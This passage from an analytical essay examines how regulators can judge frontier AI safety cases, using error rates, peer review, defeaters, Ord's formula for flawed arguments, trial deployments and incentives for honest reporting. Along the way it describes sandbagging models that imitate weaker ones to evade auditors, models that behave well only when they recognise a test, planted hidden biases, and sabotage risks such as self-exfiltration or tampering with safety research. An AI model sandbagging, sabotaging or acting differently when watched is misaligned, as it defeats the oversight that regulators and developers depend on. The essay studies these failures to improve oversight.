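Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. Another agent built by Bricken and colleagues found some behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. Such methods can therefore find natural flaws, but there is no way to count the ones the agent missed.

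A regulator could get some evidence about natural flaws in two other ways. When users find a serious flaw after release, the regulator could have a new team repeat the original audit without telling the team what users had found. It could also have two teams audit the same model separately. If one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, and the two teams together have missed about six. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same flaws.

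### What is a clean result worth?

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the evaluation misses 30% of dangerous models but never flags a safe one. Of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 100 dangerous models, 30 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 30 in 930 chance of being dangerous, or about 3%.

In general, if the prior probability of danger is d and the miss rate is m, the probability after a clean result is

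dm / (dm + 1 − d).

A second evaluation with the same miss rate reduces the risk by a similar amount only if it can catch the dangerous models that the first one missed.

| Evidence | Dangerous models among those still passing | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| One clean result | 30 of 930 | 3.2% |
| A second clean result, with independent misses | 9 of 909 | 1.0% |
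| A second clean result, where the second test catches only a tenth of what the first missed | 27 of 927 | 2.9% |
| A second clean result, with exactly the same blind spot | 30 of 930 | 3.2% |

Both tests can have a true miss rate of 30% in every row, so the regulator cannot tell from the two rates which row applies. It also needs to know whether the tests miss the same models. Mukundan and colleagues point out more generally that several indicators may agree only because they share a bias.

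In the British game, for example, the red team trained one sandbagger to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Neither reading its transcripts nor trying new prompts exposed it, because both methods relied on what the model wrote. Training the model on a correct answer, which was a different kind of test, did expose it.

The result also depends heavily on whether the evaluation catches natural flaws as often as planted ones. If it misses 30% of planted flaws but 80% of natural ones, a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 8%. False alarms might also get officials used to dismissing warnings. If the evaluation in the example flagged 20% of safe models, it would flag 180 safe models and 70 dangerous ones.

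Error rate can be used if it is adapted, and adapting it is worthwhile because it is the only Daubert criterion that gives the regulator a number to calculate with. The regulator or an independent body should plant flaws in some models, using several methods, and include other models that are sound. The developer should then report its misses and false alarms separately for each method. These auditing games could not confirm a failure rate of one in a million, because they measure whether auditors can find a flaw, not how often it will cause harm.

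### Peer review

A regulator can learn little about a particular safety case from a journal article about an evaluation method. The regulator should ask who outside the company examined the evidence for this model, what they saw, and whether they were free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

The best answers in 2026 come from reviews like METR's. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with an internal review as well as METR's. The developer in the running example has no comparable review of its internal data.

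A developer could nominally satisfy the peer-review criterion by citing a peer-reviewed article about its method while using a later version of the method or applying it to a very different model. Afroze describes this problem in forensic software, where the version that researchers validated may not be the one that produced the evidence in court. The problem is worse for frontier models, because a developer may replace a model before a journal accepts the article about it.

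Trade secrets are another obstacle, but courts can order disclosure while limiting how the information is used. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of a DNA analysis program to show its source code to the defence under a protective order, though other courts had refused similar requests. An AI regulator with the necessary powers could order disclosure on similar terms.

With these changes, regulators can use the peer review criterion, provided they count only reviews of the actual safety case by people who had access to the evidence.

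### Controlling standards

Here the regulator would ask what written procedure the testers had to follow, who wrote it, and who would notice if they didn't follow it. In the running example, the developer probably decided for itself which 1,000 tasks to use, how long they lasted, and what counted as a severe failure.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, although the evaluations have not gone through the process that gives standards their authority. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and ways to deal with opposing views. In other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and evaluations then check whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluation often comes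 first and takes the place of the standard. Developers and other groups constantly publish new evaluations, often with little attention to conflicts of interest. There is little agreement on which evaluation to use for which purpose, so a company can choose the ones it prefers.

A developer could easily satisfy this criterion on paper by writing down what it already does, calling the document a standard, and certifying that its staff followed it. Firearms examiners also had a written standard, but whether it was met depended on whether the examiner was convinced.

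Abdu and Jacobs do not think that making evaluations more like standards would be enough, because someone would still have to make the political decisions about whose safety matters and which harms to measure. They want agreement on the goals before anyone designs the tests, with the public represented. This seems right for the definition of severe harm but excessive for technical details, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, which a regulator could require developers to set before testing.

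Some of the talk about standards is also more candid than the critique suggests. Abdu and Jacobs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of aircraft and cars. They treat this as an argument for delaying regulation, but it is also a fair description and a good reason not to give a developer much credit for following a standard.

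For now, this criterion is misleading, because having a procedure shows at most that the testers were consistent, and they may have consistently made the same mistake.

### General acceptance

Officials would ask whether independent researchers accept that a clean result on this evaluation shows that a model is safe.

An honest developer could not claim that its evaluations are generally accepted as valid. Buhl and colleagues reported "significant disagreement" about the validity of evaluations in 2024, and the 2025 studies that Abdu and Jacobs cite are no more favourable. The developer could still nominally satisfy the criterion by pointing out that its competitors use the same evaluation, but this only shows that the evaluation is popular among companies that all want their models to pass, and the whole industry would share any blind spot it has.

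Well-known methods can also do badly when someone measures them. In *AuditBench*, two familiar tools for reading a model's internal activity, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, gave the agent little overall benefit on any type of model. (Sparse autoencoders did help in particular cases. With one group of models, they raised the agent's success at finding a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8.)

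General acceptance of a method is misleading as evidence for a safety case. But if most independent researchers who have studied a method think it does not work, a regulator should want a very good explanation from a developer that relies on it.

### The analytical gap

The regulator can ask today, without any new research, what connects the developer's data to its conclusion apart from the developer's own word. In the running example, the claimed failure rate is 3,000 times lower than the 0.3% upper bound that the clean runs support. That gap would remain even if the tests perfectly resembled real use, so the developer's claim depends on the unpublished data to close it.

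The best answer available in 2026 would be to let the regulator see those data or to make a smaller claim. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions that rely on an AI system's output to say what will happen if the evidence falls short, such as narrower use or withdrawal of the claim. Their example is software that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs. Good test results justify using it for that task, but using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic needs further evidence. Our developer might likewise claim only that severe failures occur less than 0.3% of the time on tasks like those it tested, and ask permission to offer the model for those tasks.

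A developer could hide the gap between its evidence and its conclusion behind many small steps, each with a citation, as Joiner's experts did with their studies of other workers and other chemicals. It could also use vague words, such as saying that 1,000 runs without a failure are "consistent with" a failure rate of one in a million, when they are also consistent with a rate of one in 1,000. Officials can counter both tactics by asking for the strongest claim that each piece of evidence supports by itself.

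Regulators can use this criterion now. It requires less technical knowledge than the others, since an official can often see that a conclusion goes beyond the data without knowing what the right conclusion is.

### Research done independently of the decision

Taken literally, Judge Kozinski's question would count against almost every safety case, because developers test a new model to decide whether to release it. A regulator should instead ask whether the testers could have changed the test or withheld the result once they saw it was unfavourable.

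Some useful research does not depend on any particular release. The British institute and *AuditBench* have both published their flawed models, so other researchers can measure how well an auditing method works without a product's release depending on the result. Such research can still have ties to the industry, however, and several *AuditBench* researchers work at Anthropic.

Companies can also prevent independent research. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI system when it found that the contract prohibited any "test or review" of it. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. If a developer's terms forbid customers to test its model, a lack of published criticism is not evidence that the model is safe.

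A developer could technically pass by paying a university team to run the tests while controlling which results appear. It could also cite independent research on an older model and let the reader assume that the new one is similar.

The criterion is usable once adapted, and adapting it takes little effort. Before testing starts, the developer would give the regulator its list of tasks, its definition of severe failure and the result it would accept as a pass. It would then have to report every run, including those it stopped early. In the running example, officials could find out whether there were any runs besides the 1,000 clean ones.

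## How much weight should the unchecked part of an argument get?

Even after a regulator has applied every useful criterion, a safety case will usually contain claims that nobody outside the company has checked, or that nobody can check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to think about what remains. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake, so the total risk has two parts:

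total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

The developer in the running example claims a failure rate of one in a million. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and that if it is unsound, one use in a thousand would end in severe failure. The overall failure rate is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million, eleven times the claimed rate. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the overall rate is about 101 in a million.

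| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total, if 1 use in 10,000 would then fail | Total, if 1 use in 1,000 would then fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 2 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 20% | 21 in a million | 201 in a million |

A bolder claim would hardly change these totals. If the developer had claimed a failure rate of one in a billion, a 1% chance of a flaw in the argument and a failure rate of one in a thousand if it is flawed would still give a total of about 10 in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that such an estimate is wrong must be far greater.

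Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk just as easily as understate it. But when the claimed risk is already close to zero, the true risk can be much higher than claimed and only slightly lower.

### Where the numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The share of flawed papers is higher, since many are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Long arguments are especially prone to error. An analysis of whether an American particle collider could destroy the Earth put the risk below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error,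 the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

The collider's safety argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw did not change the conclusion.

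For frontier AI, the best evidence would be a record of how earlier safety arguments fared under review. Reviewers have examined only a handful so far, and they found serious flaws in DeepMind's safety case and in the argument about automated research that METR examined in May 2026. A 1% chance of a flaw therefore looks much too low. But METR still thought the risk was very low in the situation it reviewed, so officials should estimate separately how likely an argument is to be flawed and how dangerous the model would be if it were.

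The second estimate is harder to make. The 1,000 clean runs support a failure rate of at most 0.3% only if the tests resemble real use, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Officials could ask the developer to describe, for each main assumption, what would happen if it were false.

A second argument can greatly reduce the total if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the running example falls to 1.1 in a million. Physicists similarly argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, and also that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

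Anthropic hoped to do the same for AI. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company had planned three largely separate arguments: that its model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do considerable harm. The evidence about its intentions could not rule out rare lapses, and no frontier developer had all the monitoring the third argument required. Anthropic instead defended and combined a few dozen smaller claims. Many of those claims probably depend on one another, so a regulator should not treat them as independent.

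### Finding the flaws

Ord's formula shows why hidden flaws matter but not how to find them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method for this. Its goal is a safety case with no remaining credible doubts that would change the decision.

Reviewers start by listing defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some show that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because no test lasted more than an hour. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as a severe failure during the company's own use of the model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a claim counts as unsupported until someone has dealt with the defeaters against it. Every claim that depends on it also counts as unsupported, up to the main claim of the argument.

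A separate team can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not safe. It has the easier job, because one strong defeater is enough. The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used this method and wrote three counter-cases. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, these argued that:

- the tests could not establish that the model lacked the dangerous abilities;
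- DeepMind had relied on human oversight without specifying what it consisted of;
- tests of the finished model cannot justify its release without evidence about how the company builds and manages its models.

The next step is to ask whether the evidence favours the claim over its rivals. Bloomfield and Rushby do this by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. In the running example, the 1,000 clean runs would have a 99.9% chance of occurring if the developer's claim were true.

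| Rival to the claim of one in a million | Chance of 1,000 clean runs if the rival is true | How strongly the runs favour the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 use in 100 fails | 0.004% | About 23,000 to 1 |
| 1 use in 1,000 fails | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 use in 10,000 fails | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| The model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and recognised all of these | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The same evidence counts overwhelmingly against the first rival but gives no reason to reject the last. A developer that reports only that its tests "support" the claim hasn't said which rivals the tests rule out.

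Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to software that judges whether each test was passed. Suppose engineers checked the software on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed. The result would have been the same whether or not the software can judge the new requirements, so it is no evidence that the software can. An AI developer that checked its automatic grader only on its previous model may have the same problem.

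DeepMind's reviewers made these comparisons in words rather than numbers. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it was not reliably stealthy in real use. The two reviewers found the exercise valuable, though its results were not directly useful.

Some doubts will remain, and a regulator should require the developer to record them, estimate the risk they leave, and explain why that risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues explain that in other industries a named duty holder decides whether to accept such a risk or spend more on reducing it. DeepMind listed several important defeaters, but the reviewers found no estimate of the risk they left and no explanation of why it was acceptable.

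### Can confidence be a number?

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in a safety case. They distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it, using weather forecasting as an analogy. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one.

Barrett and colleagues examined one small part of an argument about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The claim requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within five more, and shut the model down within another. Counting the supporting assumptions, seven things must be true. If they are independent, confidence in each must be about 99.3% for overall confidence to reach 95%, because 0.993⁷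 ≈ 0.95. With illustrative figures between 60% and 90%, overall confidence was only 17%, and a full safety case would have many more parts.

They suggest getting the individual figures with the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. They tried it with 50 copies of a small OpenAI model playing different experts. The copies judged that seven of eight defeaters to a published safety case template were more likely than not to hold. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

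Barrett and colleagues also propose showing executives and officials a diagram that separates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, scientific agreement and numerical confidence. An evaluator would add a written statement of why they accept the claim, which doubts they explored, and what evidence could disprove it. This statement seems the most useful of their proposals, because the independent adviser on the Nimrod could hardly have written one without reading the safety case.

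Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents. By Barrett's count, 13 had negative views of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Most relied on reviews, checklists and lists of defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposed numerical methods and found that all could produce implausible results. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that engineers have no good reason to rely on such estimates without strong evidence that they are trustworthy.

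Multiplying the confidence in each claim also penalises thoroughness. A developer that replaces one vague claim with five precise ones will usually get a lower score, because each claim adds some doubt. A regulator that required 95% confidence would therefore reward vagueness. Barrett and colleagues recognise this problem, and they agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are mainly useful for comparing versions of an argument and seeing which doubts matter most.

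Ord's formula has the same weakness if officials treat its result as a measurement, but they can also start from an acceptable failure rate and work out how reliable the argument must be. Suppose the regulator will accept a failure rate of at most two in a million, and an unsound argument would mean one failure in a thousand uses. The chance that the argument is unsound must then be no more than 0.1%. Frontier safety cases are not yet that reliable, and officials can see this without a precise estimate.

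### Ignore the claim, or discount it?

The strictest policy is to give unchecked claims no weight. Wasil and colleagues come closest to this. They want developers to show that their risks are below limits the regulator sets, and they treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk in itself.

Giving unchecked claims no weight discards information that may be true, and it treats a developer with excellent private evidence like one with none. Defenders of this policy can answer that the first developer only has to show the regulator its evidence. That works when the evidence is confidential and the regulator can keep it secret, but not when nobody can check the claim, as with a forecast of what users will build next year. A regulator that gave no weight to claims of this kind would have to reject almost every frontier model, however careful its developer had been.

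Ord and colleagues would discount the claim instead. Critics can fairly say that the inputs to their formula are guesses, but taking a report at face value also means guessing that the chance of error is zero. Even someone who thinks this whole approach is 90% likely to be mistaken should take it seriously. If the approach would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, a 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

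Ord's formula is harder to defeat than a simpler discount, such as multiplying every claimed risk by ten. Developers could easily cancel out the multiplier by claiming a risk ten times lower, whereas the claimed figure has very little effect on the total in Ord's formula.

### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the greater the possible disaster, the smaller the probability that should concern us. It compares warnings about AI to engineers' warnings against the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart and killed its crew. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers often have to work with rough probabilities.

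Suppose a regulator accepts at most one expected death from a release, and the unchecked part of the argument adds a 10 in a million chance of the worst event. If that event would kill 1,000 people, the added risk is 0.01 expected deaths, which is acceptable. If it would kill a million, the added risk is 10 expected deaths, which is not. The regulator could reasonably accept the same unchecked claim in the first case and reject it in the second.

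The usual objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the possible harm is large enough, anyone can block anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues have a more general reply. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A regulator could apply this by asking for a plausible account of how the harm would happen before raising the standard.

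Other industries set stricter standards when more is at stake. DeepMind's reviewers borrowed a method from the car industry, which rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people would be exposed to the hazard and how easily someone could control it. They concluded that DeepMind's argument needed a high level of rigour, partly because they could not tell how widely Google would use the model.

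### Provisional approval

A regulator can also accept an unchecked claim for a limited time and on a limited scale, while watching for evidence against it. British nuclear regulators do this with hold points and regular reviews. However, Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made.

In the running example, the regulator could limit the model to 1,000 real tasks a day for a week. If the true rate of severe failure is one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no failure in those 7,000 tasks is below 0.1%. A week without a severe failure would therefore reduce the 1% chance of that flaw to about one in 100,000, and the total risk would be barely higher than the developer claims. If the flaw existed, the trial would cause about seven severe failures, compared with 7,000 in a week of full release.

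A short trial is much less useful for detecting smaller errors in the claimed failure rate. If the true rate is one in 100,000, ten times the claim, the week has a 93% chance of passing without a severe failure. The calculation also assumes that early users do the same things as later ones, that someone notices each failure, and that the model does not behave better while the regulator is watching closely.

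Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who relies on monitoring to catch cyberattacks because nobody can test in advance for attacks that nobody has thought of. They point out that, for the same reason, nobody can be sure the monitoring would recognise such an attack. They tentatively suggest relying more on resilience, arguing that people could withstand the harm and recover from it. This might work for a cyberattack that closes some businesses for a day, but not for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. Provisional approval is therefore best for failures that are visible, fairly frequent and survivable.

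An approval of this kind needs an expiry date to keep the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to justify the model again using what it had learned from real use. The regulator may find the date hard to enforce once many customers depend on the model.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Some researchers object to asking a company to argue that its model is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, believes that writing a safety case is bad for people's thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence about risk. Bowman gives a different reason for Anthropic's decision to write a risk report instead of a safety case. He says that in other industries "safety case" often implies rigorous methods based on decades of experience with failure rates, and that AI safety has not reached that level.

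Anthropic's first report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. The team chose nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of itself, and explained why each was unlikely. The work also had practical benefits, such as showing that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine.

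Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to bad safety cases. Barrett and colleagues would counter the confirmation bias that worried Leveson by adding challengers who want to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. The challengers would provide a balance, much as a prosecutor does to a defence lawyer, but only if they see enough of the evidence.

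The company has the same motive whatever the document is called. The survey of 16 employees, whose lowest option was "less than 50%", appeared in a risk report. A risk report also doesn't have to show that the risk is below a set limit, so a regulator could read that the risk is "very low" and still not know whether it is low enough. The regulator could ask for an open account of the risks and set the limit itself. It would also have to set a deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but did not publish the report on it until the autumn.

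### Making false claims expensive

A regulator can give more weight to an unchecked claim if the developer would lose a lot by getting it wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes several ways to make developers' claims easier to verify, including outside audits, shared records of incidents, and bounties for people who find safety flaws. It acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments also need to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

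Fines for false statements are the most obvious incentive. Suppose a developer gains $100 million by exaggerating a claim so that it can release a model a month early, and has a 10% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the gain. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the European Union's limit of 3% of turnover reaches $1 billion only for companies with annual sales above about $33 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost. But a fine does little to prevent honest overconfidence, and a vague claim is hard to prove false. The regulator should therefore ask for specific statements, such as that no internal test contradicts the claim.

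A developer's false statement is more likely to be exposed if employees can safely report it. If 20 people know about a hidden test result and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10%, that rises to 88%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but colleagues who own shares in the company may all stay silent. The developer could also restrict the result to three people, which at 5% each would cut the chance to 14%. Whistleblowers cannot reveal a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed.

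Scoring a developer's predictions can reveal honest mistakes as well as lies. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If a developer gives a 20% chance that users will report a certain failure within three months, it scores 0.64 if they do and 0.04 if they don't. A developer that really believes 20% can expect an average score of 0.16. Saying 5% to look safer would raise that to about 0.18, so a developer that cares about its score does best by reporting what it believes.

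The regulator could make the developer care by using the developer's record to decide how much to trust its next argument. Under the rule Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, a developer whose last 20 safety arguments all held up would still have a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, of being wrong next time. In the running example, that gives a total risk of about 46 in a million. The developer would need 98 successes in a row to bring the chance of a flaw down to 1%.

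No developer has a record like that, and few safety arguments can be marked right or wrong soon after release. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller and more common accidents. This would provide results much sooner, but a good record on these accidents is weaker evidence about catastrophes. The regulator should also choose the questions, since a developer could pick ones it was sure to get right.
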